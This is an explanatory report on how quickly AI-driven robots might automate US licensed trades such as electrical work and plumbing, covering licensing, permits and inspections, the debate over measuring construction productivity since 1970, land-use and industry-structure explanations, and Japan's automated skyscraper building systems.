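# How Fast Could AI-Driven Robots Automate the Licensed Building Trades?

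## What are the licensed building trades, and what would automating them mean?

The licensed building trades are construction work that only licensed people, or people they supervise, may legally do. In the United States, they usually include electrical work, plumbing and gas piping, and often heating and cooling. Framing, drywall and painting are usually not included. States and cities set the rules, so the list varies by place.

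Automating these trades would mean having machines do the manual work, such as drilling, pulling cable and joining pipe, and make at least some of the decisions that go with it. Those decisions matter too, because customers pay electricians in large part for knowing where to drill and when to stop.

### Which trades, and how many people

Electricians are the largest licensed group. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Electricians*, they held about 821,000 jobs in 2025, and most states require them to pass a test and hold a licence. Most states also license plumbers. The bureau's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* reports 510,600 jobs across the three trades. Plumbers install gas pipes in homes, and some states require a special licence for work on gas lines.

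More than 400,000 people work in heating and cooling. According to the bureau's *Heating, Air Conditioning, and Refrigeration Mechanics and Installers*, they may need a licence or certification. Only some states and localities license them, but those who handle refrigerants need a federal certificate. The Institute for Justice's *HVAC Contractor (Residential) Licensing* found that, in 2022, 35 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia licensed residential heating and cooling contractors, the people or firms that sell the job to a homeowner.

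Carpenters, painters and drywall installers generally need no trade licence, though some states license the contractors who sell painting or drywall work. The bureau's *Carpenters*, which covers house framers among others, gives 889,700 jobs and lists no trade licence among the requirements. Painters held 326,900 jobs, and the only trade licence that the bureau's *Painters, Construction and Maintenance* mentions is one that some states require for removing lead paint. The 118,000 people covered by the bureau's *Drywall Installers, Ceiling Tile Installers, and Tapers* typically learn on the job in up to a year.

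The three groups that states often license account for more than 1.7 million jobs, and the three that states mostly do not license account for about 1.33 million. The first figure overstates the number of licence holders because it includes apprentices, heating and cooling workers in states with no licence, electricians employed in factories, and fitters who look after pipes in power plants. It also leaves out helpers, who fetch, hold and carry for the licensed person. The bureau's *Construction Laborers and Helpers* lists 65,000 helpers to electricians and 45,300 to plumbers and other pipe workers.

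### Code, licence, permit and inspection

Four legal instruments govern this work, and they govern different things.

A building code is a legally binding set of technical rules for constructing buildings, including their wiring and pipes. American electrical rules are mostly based on the National Electrical Code, a model code written by a private standards body, the National Fire Protection Association. It has legal force only once a state or city adopts it, often with changes. The rules are very specific. For example, in the living rooms and bedrooms of a new house, no point along a usable stretch of wall may be more than six feet from an outlet, so that people can plug in a lamp without an extension cord across the floor.

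A licence permits a person to do a kind of work. Most licensed trades have three ranks. An apprentice learns under supervision, usually for four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year and some classroom teaching. A journeyman (the bureau writes "journey worker") has finished that training, has passed an exam where the state requires one, and may work without close supervision. A master has more experience, has usually passed a further exam, and is legally responsible for the work. The *50-State Construction Licensing Compliance Guide* from Harbor Compliance, a firm that sells help with licence paperwork, reports that many states require at least two years as a journeyman before a plumber can apply to become a master. Master plumbers can supervise others, take out permits and run a plumbing business.

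The details vary by state. According to a State of Utah list of other states' licences, Arizona leaves the licensing of journeyman electricians to local governments, while Florida's local governments issue journeyman licences that can be valid statewide. Electricians' exams mostly test knowledge of the electrical code. Utah also gives its residential electricians a practical exam, which about half of the 143 candidates passed in one undated batch of results.

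A permit is official permission to start a particular job at a particular address. An inspection is the official check that the finished work meets the code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists building inspectors as a separate occupation whose work also covers zoning rules and contract specifications.

The usual reason for all of this is safety, specifically the danger of hidden mistakes. A loose connection inside a wall can heat up for years before it starts a fire. Bad wiring in an appliance can make its metal case live. Leaking gas can explode, a badly vented boiler can fill a bedroom with carbon monoxide, and a wrong pipe connection can draw dirty water into the drinking supply. Neither the homeowner nor the next buyer can judge any of this by looking at a finished wall. The work also endangers the people who do it, and the bureau lists shocks, falls and burns among electricians' common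 injuries.

Some people doubt that every licence is worth the burden it imposes. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing rules it considers needless, ranks heating and cooling contractors' licences eighth for average burden among the occupations it studied. Sixteen states had no state licence for that work in 2022, which at least shows that lawmakers disagree about when work is dangerous enough to need one.

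The code and the inspection apply to the cable in the wall, whoever or whatever installed it, but the licence applies to a person. In most places the permit does too, because officials normally issue it only to a licence holder or, in some places, to a homeowner working on their own house. A robot could therefore in principle install cable that any inspector would pass and still not be legally allowed to do the job, depending on how each state words its law.

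### Wiring a new house

An electrician's work on a new three-bedroom house starts with the drawings, which show where the outlets, switches and lights go. The electrician groups these into circuits and adds up the expected load of the stove, the dryer, the air conditioner and perhaps a car charger. The total determines the size of the supply from the street and of the panel, the metal box of circuit breakers where every circuit begins. The master electrician or the contractor then applies to the city or county for a permit, describes the work and pays a fee.

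The next stage is rough-in, when electricians run the cable before the walls are closed. It starts once the carpenters have put up the frame and roof, and usually after the plumbers and duct installers have run their pipes and ducts, because cable is easier to route around obstacles. A journeyman and an apprentice nail a plastic box to a stud (one of the upright timbers in the wall) wherever an outlet or switch will go. They drill holes through the studs, pull cable from the panel to the first box and on to the next, staple it in place and leave several inches of spare wire in each box. They do much of this on a ladder or on their knees.

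All of this work involves small decisions. A hole too near the face of a stud puts the cable within reach of a drywall screw, so the electrician drills further back or nails a steel plate over the spot. Each box may hold only a limited number of wires, since crowded connections overheat and are easy to damage. If the plumber has run a pipe where the drawing shows a switch, somebody has to move the switch, check that a person coming through the door can still reach it, and tell the builder.

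Work then stops for the rough-in inspection. An inspector checks the holes, staples, boxes and grounding wires, which give stray current a safe path. If something is wrong, the electrician fixes it and the inspector comes back. Other crews put in the insulation and hang the drywall only after the wiring passes, and from then on nobody can see the cable without cutting a hole.

Weeks later the electricians return to do the finish work. They strip the wire ends, connect the outlets and switches, hang the lights, attach each circuit to its breaker and test everything. The work takes dexterity because the stiff copper wire has to fold neatly back into a small box. At the final inspection, the inspector tests a sample of outlets, checks the panel and its labels, and signs off. In most places the owner cannot legally move in until the electrical work and the other trades' work have passed inspection.

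Much of this work is repetitive, and it happens in an open frame with drawings to follow. A house has dozens of similar boxes and hundreds of similar holes.

### Finding a fault in an eighty-year-old house

An electrician might be called to a mid-1940s house where two bedroom outlets have gone dead and the hall light flickers. There are no drawings, and three or four owners have made changes, some without a permit.

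The electrician first asks when the problem began and whether anyone was running a heater or hanging a picture, then checks the panel for a tripped breaker. If no breaker has tripped, the electrician tests the dead outlets with a meter. The bureau gives nearly the same example of the critical thinking the trade needs, in which an outlet does not work and the electrician measures voltage, amperage or resistance to decide what to do next. A reading of zero volts could mean a break in the wire that brings the current or in the one that takes it back. A second measurement against a ground tells the two apart, but many houses of that age have no ground at the outlet.

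The electrician then searches for the fault by working out which outlets and lights share the circuit and guessing the cable's route between them. They open a box near the middle and test there, which rules out about half of the possibilities. The insulation on old wire can crumble when touched, so opening a box can create a new fault. Wire colour is unreliable, because the cloth covering has darkened and an earlier owner may have swapped the wires. The fault might be a failed joint in a box that somebody buried under the attic insulation decades ago.

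Remaking the joint may take ten minutes, but the electrician still has to decide whether the other joints are failing too, whether the circuit is safe to turn back on tonight, and how to explain to the owner that a small repair has revealed a large problem. The electrician also has to make a legal judgement. Codes generally let old wiring stay if it was legal when installed, but new work must meet current rules, and replacing a run of cable may need a permit where remaking a joint does not. If the cable does need replacing, the electrician has to "fish" it, which means feeding a stiff tape through a closed wall by feel and using it to pull the new cable back through.

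The bureau also notes that installing systems in new buildings is often less complicated than maintaining them in existing ones, because the wiring is easier to get at. Plumbing shows a similar difference. WHYY's *Why trade jobs like plumbing are safe from A.I.*, an undated story from Philadelphia's public radio station, contrasts a cramped city rowhome with rusty pipe and a sleek modern condo with new fixtures. The computer scientist Nikhil Krishnaswamy told the station that robots might manage the plumbing in office buildings if people tore the buildings down and rebuilt them so that robots could get around. The robots he described are now out of date, but old rowhomes still have the same cramped spaces and rusty pipe.

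### Feasible, permitted, adopted

So "when will robots replace electricians?" contains at least three questions, and they have different answers.

Work is feasible when a robot can do it reliably and to a standard that an inspector would pass. It is permitted when the law lets a robot do it, alone or under a licensed person's supervision. It is adopted when robots take over a large share of the hours that people in the trade now work. Feasibility depends on the job as well as the robot, and wiring a new house may well become feasible years before finding a fault in an old one. Work also doesn't have to become feasible, permitted and adopted in that order. For example, a state could allow supervised robots before any robot was good enough to use.

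Two forecasters can expect the same future and still give very different dates for automation, because they mean different things by it. Suppose one says robots will be wiring houses by 2031 and the other says 2050 (both dates are invented). The first may mean the year a machine wires one new house in a trial, and the second the year robots do most of the country's electrical work hours, including those in attics. Both could be right if a trial succeeds in 2031, a handful of states allow the machines by 2036, and contractors then buy them over a long period while old houses still need people. Debating how quickly robots are improving would not resolve the difference, because the forecasters may already agree about that.

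Readers of published figures can also confuse feasibility with adoption. The bureau projects that electricians' jobs will grow by 9 per cent between 2025 and 2035, to 896,900, and plumbers' jobs by 7 per cent. These employment projections bear on adoption but are almost no guide to feasibility. Both could hold even if a robot could wire a new house in 2031, provided that few contractors owned one by 2035 or that demand for electrical work grew faster than robots took it over. In the WHYY story, the master plumber Roger Wakefield expected it to be a long time before a robot could dig a ditch, carry the pipe over and join it properly. His forecast is about feasibility, and a good robot could prove it wrong even if no plumber lost work that year.

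## Has construction productivity really stagnated?

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker. In American construction the usual measures have fallen since about 1970, while output per worker in the whole economy has more than doubled. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how much of the fall is real. After the most careful correction, construction productivity is nearly flat, which still leaves it far behind other industries.

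Construction's productivity record is relevant here because robots that took over a large share of a trade's hours would raise output per hour of human work. Builders have already bought several generations of labour-saving tools, from nail guns to ready-made roof trusses, so the record gives some idea of how much such tools together raise productivity across a whole industry.

### From spending to productivity

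To calculate construction productivity, the Bureau of Labor Statistics starts with estimates of what customers spent on 22 kinds of construction, from houses to highways, as the Federal Reserve economists Garcia and Molloy explain in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction* (2023). It divides each amount by a price index for that kind of construction, called a deflator, to remove the effect of inflation. It then adds up the results and divides the total by the labour used in the whole industry.

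The choice of deflator can determine whether productivity appears to have risen or fallen. In an invented example, a country's builders take in $200 million one year with 1,000 workers, and $600 million thirty years later with 1,500. Revenue per worker doubles, from $200,000 to $400,000. With a deflator that rises by 60 per cent over that period, the later figure is worth $250,000 in the earlier year's money, and measured productivity has risen by a quarter. With a deflator that rises by 150 per cent, it is worth $160,000, and measured productivity has fallen by a fifth.

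Building prices are hard to measure because buildings differ so much. A new house costs more than it did in 1987 partly because of inflation in building prices and partly because the house is better. The Census Bureau tries to separate the two with a statistical model that relates the price of new houses to features such as size, number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and type of heating, and then estimates what the same house would have cost in each year. The model doesn't include the windows' insulation, the kitchen counters or the durability of the materials. If those improve, the bureau counts the resulting price increase as inflation, and measured output comes out too low. Garcia and Molloy calculate that an error in this price index would affect nearly half of measured construction output, because statisticians also use it for other kinds of building.

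### The fall since 1970

*The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) provides the best-known series. It uses national accounts data to measure value added (revenue minus the cost of materials and services from other firms) per full-time worker, after inflation. This measure grew faster in construction than in the whole economy through the 1950s and well into the 1960s. Construction's figure then began to fall, and by 2020 it was about 40 per cent lower than in 1970. Manufacturing, which also puts physical objects together, raised its labour productivity more than nine-fold between 1950 and 2020.

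More recent figures are slightly less bleak. Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates in *Why Has Productivity in the US Construction Industry Stagnated?* that construction productivity has fallen by an average of 0.6 per cent a year since 1965, while productivity in the wider economy has grown by about 1.6 per cent a year. Lesprom's *US construction labor productivity falls 30% from 1970 to 2024*, citing the bank's figures, puts the total fall between 1970 and 2024 at 30 per cent.

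Goolsbee and Syverson also found that nearly all of the decline depends on the deflator. Between 1950 and 1969, construction prices and general prices both rose by about 2.4 per cent a year. From 1970 on, general prices rose by 3.37 per cent a year and construction prices by 5.47 per cent, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 2.7 over fifty years. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general price index instead, the decline vanished and construction almost kept pace with the economy. This isn't a correction, and they don't present it as one. Dividing builders' revenue by general prices measures what the money would buy in general, rather than how much the builders built. But a large error in the construction index would change the conclusion.

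Researchers checked whether measurement errors could explain the downturn that began around 1970. An error could do so only if it started growing at about that time. Three separate counts of construction workers move almost in step, with no jump at the turning point. Missing undocumented workers from the counts would bias the result the other way, by making productivity look higher than it is.

Goolsbee and Syverson then asked whether builders' costs could account for the rise in building prices. Materials prices rose about as fast as prices in general. Pay per worker rose only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than in the whole economy, and profit margins barely moved. They concluded that either each building now takes more labour and materials, or the index is wrong for some reason unrelated to more expensive inputs. Their argument has a gap, though, because a house can also get better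 by containing more of the same ordinary things, such as insulation and electrical outlets, which would not raise the price of each input.

### Counting houses instead of dollars

Counting buildings avoids the need for a price index. Goolsbee and Syverson did this for housing from 1972 on. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) extended the count back to 1900 in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* They found that new homes per construction worker were flat until the mid-1930s, climbed steeply until the early 1970s, and then fell sharply. During the boom, homes per worker often grew faster than cars per worker in the motor industry, so construction has not always been slow to improve.

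For the comparison with cars, D'Amico and colleagues counted only the employees of general contractors, the firms that run whole building jobs. This excludes road crews, as well as electricians and plumbers, who mostly look after existing buildings. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025), a review of the evidence for the Aspen Institute, adds estimates of the labour used to build a given area of housing.

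| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New homes per general contractors' employee, per year | 0.96 (1939) | 0.98 (2022) | D'Amico and colleagues |
| Cars per motor-industry employee, per year | 4.8 (1939) | about 25 (2020) | D'Amico and colleagues |
| Single-family homes per home-building employee, per year | 2.63 (early 1990s) | 2.35 (late 2010s) | Goolsbee and Syverson |
| Apartments per apartment-building employee, per year | 10.6 (early 1990s) | 10.0 (late 2010s) | Goolsbee and Syverson |
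| Labour hours per 100 square feet of housing | 85 (1962) | 86.5 (recent) | Potter |

The levels in the first and third rows differ because D'Amico and colleagues include contractors who build offices and shops, while Goolsbee and Syverson count only house builders' staff. The changes over time are what matter, and construction's are all small compared with the motor industry's.

A simple count of homes doesn't account for the growth of the average new single-family house from 1,660 square feet in 1973 to 2,480 in 2020. When Goolsbee and Syverson counted square feet instead, they found that single-family builders' productivity grew by about 0.5 per cent a year after 1990, a quarter of the rate for the whole economy. Apartment builders' productivity showed no clear trend.

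Renovation is a harder problem for the long series. If more workers now remodel kitchens, homes per worker falls even if nobody builds more slowly. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that renovation rose from 25 per cent of residential construction spending in 1970 to 37 per cent in 2024, while Potter says its share has roughly doubled since 1970 to nearly half. Potter's figure would make the correction considerably larger. D'Amico and colleagues say that correcting for both size and renovation would make productivity "constant at best", and they repeat their main finding in an April 2026 version of the paper. Goolsbee and Syverson's figures from 1990 on are less affected by renovation because they exclude remodelling firms, and homes per worker still drifts down.

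Garcia and Molloy cite a more encouraging study, which compared the labour needed for 200 building tasks in 1976 and 1998 and found that productivity had risen by 31 per cent on average. Potter compared 40 tasks using cost guides from 1954, 1985 and 2003 and found no improvement on average. Even if the larger study is right and crews do each task faster, a house could take just as long to build because it now involves more tasks. Potter gives the example of wall framing, which needs more metal ties and anchors than it did in the 1960s because codes now require more strength against wind and earthquakes. The 86.5 hours in the table therefore produced a sturdier house than the 85 hours did in 1962.

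### How much could better quality hide?

Garcia and Molloy initially doubted that an industry with nail guns, more prefabricated parts and design software had made no progress since 1987, and they tried to work out how much improvement in quality the statistics could be missing.

They began with a builders' cost guide from R.S. Means, which prices a house in much more detail than the Census Bureau does, down to the type of kitchen counter. They priced eight kinds of house in 1987 and again in 2019. The cost rose by an average of 3.2 per cent a year, the same rate as the Census Bureau's index. If hidden improvements had inflated the official index much, the cost of these more closely specified houses should have risen more slowly. This is good evidence, but it is not fully independent of Potter's, because his modern labour hours also come from estimating guides. If such guides are slow to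 reflect better methods, both results are too pessimistic.

Garcia and Molloy also looked at quality directly. New houses that tax assessors rate as high quality sell for about 18 per cent more than other new houses with the same measured features. Even under the deliberately extreme assumption that no new house was high quality in 1987 and every one was in 2019, the price index would be off by only about half a percentage point a year. Homes built in the 2000s and 2010s use almost a quarter less energy than those built in the 1970s and 1980s, but the savings add only about 0.2 per cent a year to the value of the structure.

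Their largest estimate uses a statistical method that bounds the effect of unmeasured features of houses by assuming they matter as much as measured ones, such as size and number of bathrooms. On that assumption, the single-family index overstates inflation by up to 0.8 percentage points a year. Because the index covers only part of the industry, the effect on construction as a whole is about 0.5 points. Other measurement problems add perhaps 0.1.

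With those corrections, construction productivity was essentially flat from 1987 to 2019, and its 2019 level was 21 per cent higher than the published figure. Productivity in every other major industry grew by an average of at least 1 per cent a year over the same period. Garcia and Molloy also made their own state-level estimates of productivity growth in single-family housing, and added the full 0.8 points for quality to each. Growth from 1980 to 2019 was still near zero or negative in about 80 per cent of states.

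Peng's corrections at Goldman Sachs have a similar effect, changing construction's productivity growth between 1990 and 2024 from minus 1.0 per cent a year to minus 0.3. They remove most of the decline but only about a quarter of the gap between construction and the whole economy, where productivity grew by about 2 per cent a year over most of that time.

The official price index may overstate cost growth more for apartments than for houses. Garcia and Molloy mention a study that priced two standard apartment buildings and found that costs rose by less than 2 per cent a year from 2012 to 2020, while the official index rose by 5 per cent. However, the study assumed that management and design costs rose as fast as other costs. Garcia and Molloy's national correction starts in 1987, so it cannot show how much of the 1970s fall in productivity was real. The economist Steven Allen argued in 1985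 that poor price indexes for non-residential buildings, together with a shift of workers into house building, could explain the slow productivity growth from 1968 to 1978. The case for stagnation since the late 1980s is therefore stronger than the case for a steep fall that began in 1970.

### What the newest official figures add

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has tried another way around the problem, measuring only the parts of construction that have reasonably good price indexes. In 2018, its economist Leo Sveikauskas and colleagues published results for four industries. Productivity grew in three of them and stagnated only in highway building, the trade magazine ENR reported in *Federal Economist Leads Design of a More Reliable Construction Productivity Measure*.

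The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025) brings these figures up to 2024. Productivity in building both houses and apartments fell between 2007 and 2019 and has risen since. In 2024, it rose 6.1 per cent for houses but fell 12.8 per cent for apartments. Highway productivity fell every year from 2021 to 2024. Productivity in factory construction rose 45.7 per cent in 2023 and another 16 per cent in 2024.

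Crews probably did not become more than two-thirds faster at building factories in two years. In 2023 output rose by 49.5 per cent and hours by only 2.6 per cent, but the bureau's count of hours leaves out subcontractors. If subcontractors did most of the extra work during the boom in factory building, the figure would include their output but not their hours. When the bureau's economists did include subcontractors, productivity growth was usually lower, "often by substantial margins". The four industries also employ only about 12.5 per cent of construction workers. Their figures are a fair reason to doubt a uniform decline, but they aren't evidence of a general recovery.

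### Other countries

Slow growth is common elsewhere, though the United States does worse than most. Goolsbee and Syverson looked at 29 countries from 1996 to 2019, using data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Output per construction worker fell in 16 of them and grew by an average of 0.4 per cent a year across all 29, compared with 1.6 per cent for their whole economies. A 2022 comparison reported in Scoop's *Construction Productivity Shows Room For Growth* placed New Zealand in the top half of the OECD, ahead of the United States and Japan. Some Eastern European countries did even better as they caught up with richer ones.

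These comparisons have the same measurement problem, sometimes in a worse form. In Canada, construction productivity grew by 0.53 per cent a year from 1981 to 2006, a third of the average for the business sector. Harrison (2007), in *Can Measurement Error Explain the Weakness of Productivity Growth*, examined Canada's practice of deflating construction output with an index of input costs, which tracks the prices of inputs such as lumber, cement and an hour of labour. If a crew learns to build the same house in half the hours, the house gets cheaper to build but the price of an hour doesn't change, so the statisticians miss the gain. American statisticians also use input costs for some sectors, but Garcia and Molloy estimate that this lowers measured US productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

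### Electricians and plumbers

None of these figures isolates the licensed trades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says it hopes to develop measures for several kinds of contractor, but has not published any yet. It does publish the hours worked by building equipment contractors, the group that includes electrical and plumbing firms. FRED's *Hours Worked for Construction* (2026), a data page from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that those hours roughly doubled, from 59.2 in 1987 to 118.9 in 2024, on an index where 2017 is 100. Without a matching figure for output, nobody can tell whether these firms did twice as much work or whether each job took longer.

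Counts of homes per worker don't help much here, because they mostly leave out these trades. At Potter's estimate of 86.5 hours per 100 square feet, a 2,480-square-foot house takes about 2,100 hours of work, roughly a year for one person. The builders in Goolsbee and Syverson's data finish 2.35 houses a year per employee, which is possible only if workers at other firms do more than half of the work. Many of those workers are electricians, plumbers and heating installers.

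If a robot halved the hours an electrical subcontractor spent on each new house, the bureau's productivity figure for house building would stay the same, because it doesn't include those hours. The figure for construction as a whole would rise, but only slightly, since electrical work in new houses is a small part of all construction.

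## Why did construction productivity stagnate?

Economists have blamed the stagnation on land-use rules, the nature of building work, and shortages of machinery, research, steady demand and skilled workers. Several of these causes may have operated together. Each held back earlier machines in a different way, so robots could overcome some of them and still be held back by the others.

Land-use rules, such as zoning, determine whether anyone may build on a plot and how many homes are allowed. They are separate from building codes and licences, which may also have slowed the adoption of new methods.

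### How land-use rules could slow productivity

In 1947 the firm Levitt & Sons bought 1,400 acres of farmland on Long Island and began building thousands of nearly identical houses there. The firm divided the work into 26 steps, gave each step its own team, and moved the teams from house to house. By 1948 it was finishing more than 35 houses a day.

D'Amico and colleagues argue that local land-use rules largely ended large-scale building, because a large development upsets more neighbours than a small one and is therefore harder to get approved. They use a model to work out the consequences.

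In the model, a builder asks a local board for permission to build b homes. The chance of approval is (b₀/b)^ρ, where b₀ is the largest project that officials always approve and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strict they are. In a hypothetical town where b₀ is one home and ρ is 0.5, a four-home project has a 50 per cent chance of approval and a 100-home project has a 10 per cent chance. The builder still does better by proposing 100 homes, which yields ten on average, than by proposing four, which yields two. As ρ approaches 1, the chance for 100 homes falls towards 1 per cent, so the proposal yields about one home on average, the same as asking for one. Stricter rules therefore push builders towards small proposals.

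A builder could try to make up for this by running many small projects. But in the model, the owner has limited time to supervise, and 100 sites of two houses are harder to supervise than two sites of 100. Each extra project therefore costs more to run than the one before, so small projects lead to small firms.

Small firms have less reason to invest in technology. Suppose a new tool costs $1 million to develop and saves $2,000 a house. A firm that builds 5,000 houses saves $10 million, while a firm that builds 50 saves only $100,000.

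Rules that make it expensive to start a firm instead leave fewer firms in business, and those firms tend to grow and invest more. Contractor licensing looks like a rule of this kind, so if the model is right, licensing is not why building firms are small.

Surprisingly, given the Levitt story, D'Amico and colleagues assume that the cost per home rises with the size of a project. In their model, large projects benefit from easier supervision and more spending on technology, not from crews getting faster by repeating the same house.

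### Evidence for and against the land-use explanation

The number of land-use court cases per person rose after about 1973, roughly when productivity in house building and car making diverged. This timing fits the idea that land-use regulation slowed construction productivity, but it is weak evidence by itself because many other things also changed in the 1970s.

Building firms are small. In 2012, about 40 per cent of the people employed in building new single-family houses worked for firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2 per cent in manufacturing. Among general contractors, the share of employees in workplaces with more than 20 people grew until 1972 and then fell to 53 per cent by 2016. In manufacturing, it stayed at about 91 per cent.

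No records of project size go back to the 1950s, so D'Amico and colleagues reconstructed them from property data for 167 counties, which hold about half of the US population. Starting from a random house, they looked for others built within 100 yards in the same two-year period, then searched around each of those, and counted the whole cluster as one project. The share of new homes supplied by the largest 1 per cent of projects fell from 37 per cent in 1950–51 to 24 per cent in 2018–19. But most homes always came from smaller projects, and the median project was a single house in every period.

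Conversable Economist's *Why Is Productivity Falling in the US Construction Sector* (2025) suggests a rival explanation for the shrinking projects, which is that cities ran out of large empty sites nearby. But D'Amico and colleagues found that the sites developers bought between 2013 and 2018 covered a similar range of sizes in Atlanta, which has plenty of open land, as in other cities. The blogger Austin Vernon prefers the explanation that buyers came to want more distinctive houses. If so, houses in big uniform developments should sell at a clear discount, but D'Amico and colleagues found a discount of less than 2 per cent after allowing for size, age and neighbourhood.

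They also compared cities, using an index of how strict local land-use rules are. A one-standard-deviation increase in strictness, roughly the difference between Atlanta and San Francisco, goes with about 13 per cent less revenue per construction firm and about 5 per cent less per employee. For specialty trade contractors, which include electrical and plumbing firms, the same increase goes with about 11 per cent less revenue per establishment. The 5 per cent difference in revenue per employee is small next to the gap between construction and the whole economy, which has more than doubled since 1970. But if strict rules in some places discouraged research that would have helped builders everywhere, a comparison between cities would miss that effect.

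Construction companies do little research. Over the past fifty years, those listed on the stock market spent 0.04 per cent of their revenue on research and development, compared with 3.58 per cent for listed manufacturers. Construction's share of American patents fell from 8.5 per cent in 1909 to 2.5 per cent in 2020, but it had been falling for sixty years before land-use rules tightened, so the rules cannot have started the decline. The number of construction patents better supports the theory that the rules held back innovation, because it kept fairly close to other industries' until the late 1960s and then fell behind.

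The most quoted result is an estimate of how much productivity the industry loses because many of its firms are small. In 2012, builders with at least 500 employees completed more than four times as many homes per employee as the smallest firms. D'Amico and colleagues calculated what would happen if workers moved between small and large firms until the mix of firm sizes matched manufacturing's. Good builders grow, which must explain some of the difference between firms, so the researchers had to assume how much of it size causes. Home builders would be 59.5 per cent more productive if size causes half of the difference, and 11.9 per cent if it causes a tenth. The April 2026 version of the paper keeps the estimate of about 60 per cent and still describes it as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

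The figure compares house building with manufacturing, and house building consisted mostly of small projects even in 1950. The figure therefore does not measure how much land-use rules have reduced productivity since 1970. It also does not explain why the firms are small.

The fourfold gap between large and small builders may also be exaggerated. It is measured in homes per employee of the builder, and large builders may hand more of the work to subcontractors, whose staff aren't counted. D'Amico and colleagues address this by subtracting payments to subcontractors from revenue. On that measure, across all kinds of construction, a firm ten times as large earns about 26 per cent more per employee. So larger firms seem to be more productive, but by much less than the gap in homes per employee.

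Brian Potter, who wrote the Aspen Institute review, doubts that builders gain much from size. According to Managerial Econ's *(Lack of) Economies of Scale in Home Building* (2026), a summary of Potter's *Where Are the Economies of Scale in Homebuilding* (2026), he found almost no savings from scale, even among makers of manufactured homes. Materials and labour make up 97 per cent of home-building costs, which would leave a big builder with few fixed costs to spread over more houses. The five largest builders together have less than a quarter of the market, which fits this view. If size brought large savings, one would expect the biggest builders to have undercut everyone else, at least in places with lenient rules.

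Studies of house prices don't settle whether regulation slowed construction productivity. Albouy and Ehrlich (2012), in *Housing Productivity and the Social Cost of Land-Use Restrictions*, found that strict regulation and difficult geography raise house prices well above what land and building inputs cost. That gap could come from delay and scarcity as easily as from slower crews. Conversable Economist also reports that Potter and Chad Syverson found that rising building costs did not cause the run-up in house prices in coastal cities from California to New York, which mostly have strict rules. If the rules had badly damaged builders' productivity there, building costs should have accounted for more of the increase.

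Land-use rules probably explain some of the stagnation through their effect on the largest developments, but the evidence that they explain most of it is weak. D'Amico and colleagues say it would help to study places as their rules change, which would be a much better test than comparing different places in one year.

### The nature of building work

Potter attributes most of the stagnation to the nature of construction work. Factories get more efficient mainly by repeating an operation many times and improving it, but construction offers few chances to do this.

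Sites differ in shape, slope, soil and the position of the water and power connections. About 20,000 authorities issue permits in the United States, each with its own requirements. Americans also buy only about 1 million new single-family houses a year, compared with 15 million cars and 100 billion aluminium cans. Other kinds of building are much rarer than houses.

Building in factories helps only partly, because walls and rooms are bulky to ship. A factory can usually serve only the area within about a day's drive, and it has to add structure so the pieces survive the trip. Materials also limit savings. They account for roughly half the cost of building a house, and lumber, drywall and concrete are already about as cheap per pound as anything people make. Many builders would like to replace drywall, which takes a lot of labour to install, but every alternative so far costs substantially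 more.

Another reason is that many separate subcontractors work on a house one after another, from drawings that leave a lot out, and rely on shared habits to fill the gaps. An unfamiliar method needs more detailed drawings and new training, and it may send the job far over budget. As a result, an improvement in one part of the job often adds costs in another. For example, cables cut to length in a factory would save an electrician time, but only if every stud, pipe and outlet box was exactly where the drawing put it. If the plumber had moved a pipe, some cables would be too short.

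This explanation doesn't require builders to be unusually conservative. Brian Potter says that innovations spread through construction about as fast as through car making or farming (*Brian Potter on what he has learned writing Construction Physics*, Marginal Revolution, 2025). Builders adopted power tools, roof trusses, ready-made windows and drywall in place of plaster, but costs kept rising. Bricks are no cheaper than they were in the mid-nineteenth century, despite huge improvements in brickmaking.

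Homes per worker climbed steeply between the mid-1930s and the early 1970s, even though sites were as varied then as they are now. This counts against blaming varied sites for the stagnation. D'Amico and colleagues rightly conclude that nothing about construction makes progress impossible. The Levitts avoided the problem of varied sites by buying enough flat land to repeat the same work from house to house. Vernon reports that mass builders of the period cut costs by 20 to 30 per cent compared with similar houses.

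But the boom may have been smaller than it looks from the count of homes. Potter cites a government study which found that the labour in new houses fell from 85 hours per 100 square feet in 1962 to 82 in 1969, an improvement of about half a per cent a year, while homes per worker were supposedly soaring. Some of the boom was also a one-time gain, such as the switch from plaster to drywall. The boom shows that a builder who controls thousands of plots can overcome Potter's obstacles, but it is weaker evidence that productivity could have kept growing at that pace.

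### Japan's skyscraper factories

Japan's attempt to overcome the same obstacles with robots is the closest thing to a historical trial of the idea. *Japan's Skyscraper Factories* (Potter, 2021) describes how the country's largest construction companies began developing robots for building sites in the late 1970s, with help from the trade ministry. The first, in 1983, sprayed fireproofing. By the 1990s, Japanese firms had developed more than 100 kinds of task-specific robot, for jobs such as finishing concrete, welding and placing wallboard.

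Many of the robots did their task very efficiently, but they took a long time to set up and take down. They couldn't reach into narrow spaces in buildings that weren't designed for robots. People had to keep a safe distance from them, which held up other crews. Even when a robot finished early, the job often had to wait for another step.

From the mid-1980s the companies therefore changed the site to suit the robots. They built a covered factory on top of the unfinished building. In Shimizu's SMART system, lifts raised steel beams, concrete floor slabs and wall panels to the top, overhead hoists moved them into position, and robots welded the steel. Workers fitted out the lower floors inside the factory while the machines put up the frame above them. When a floor was complete, jacks raised the whole factory by one storey. Architects also had to simplify the buildings' layouts and redesign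 their joints.

The systems worked, and builders used them on at least 60 projects. They reduced labour by 20 to 70 per cent, depending on the task, and one system needed a quarter of the usual labour to put up a floor. The time savings were smaller. Shimizu reported that SMART shortened construction by 15 per cent on tall enough buildings. Setting up a factory usually took about a month and sometimes up to three, so another company's system saved no time on an eight-storey building.

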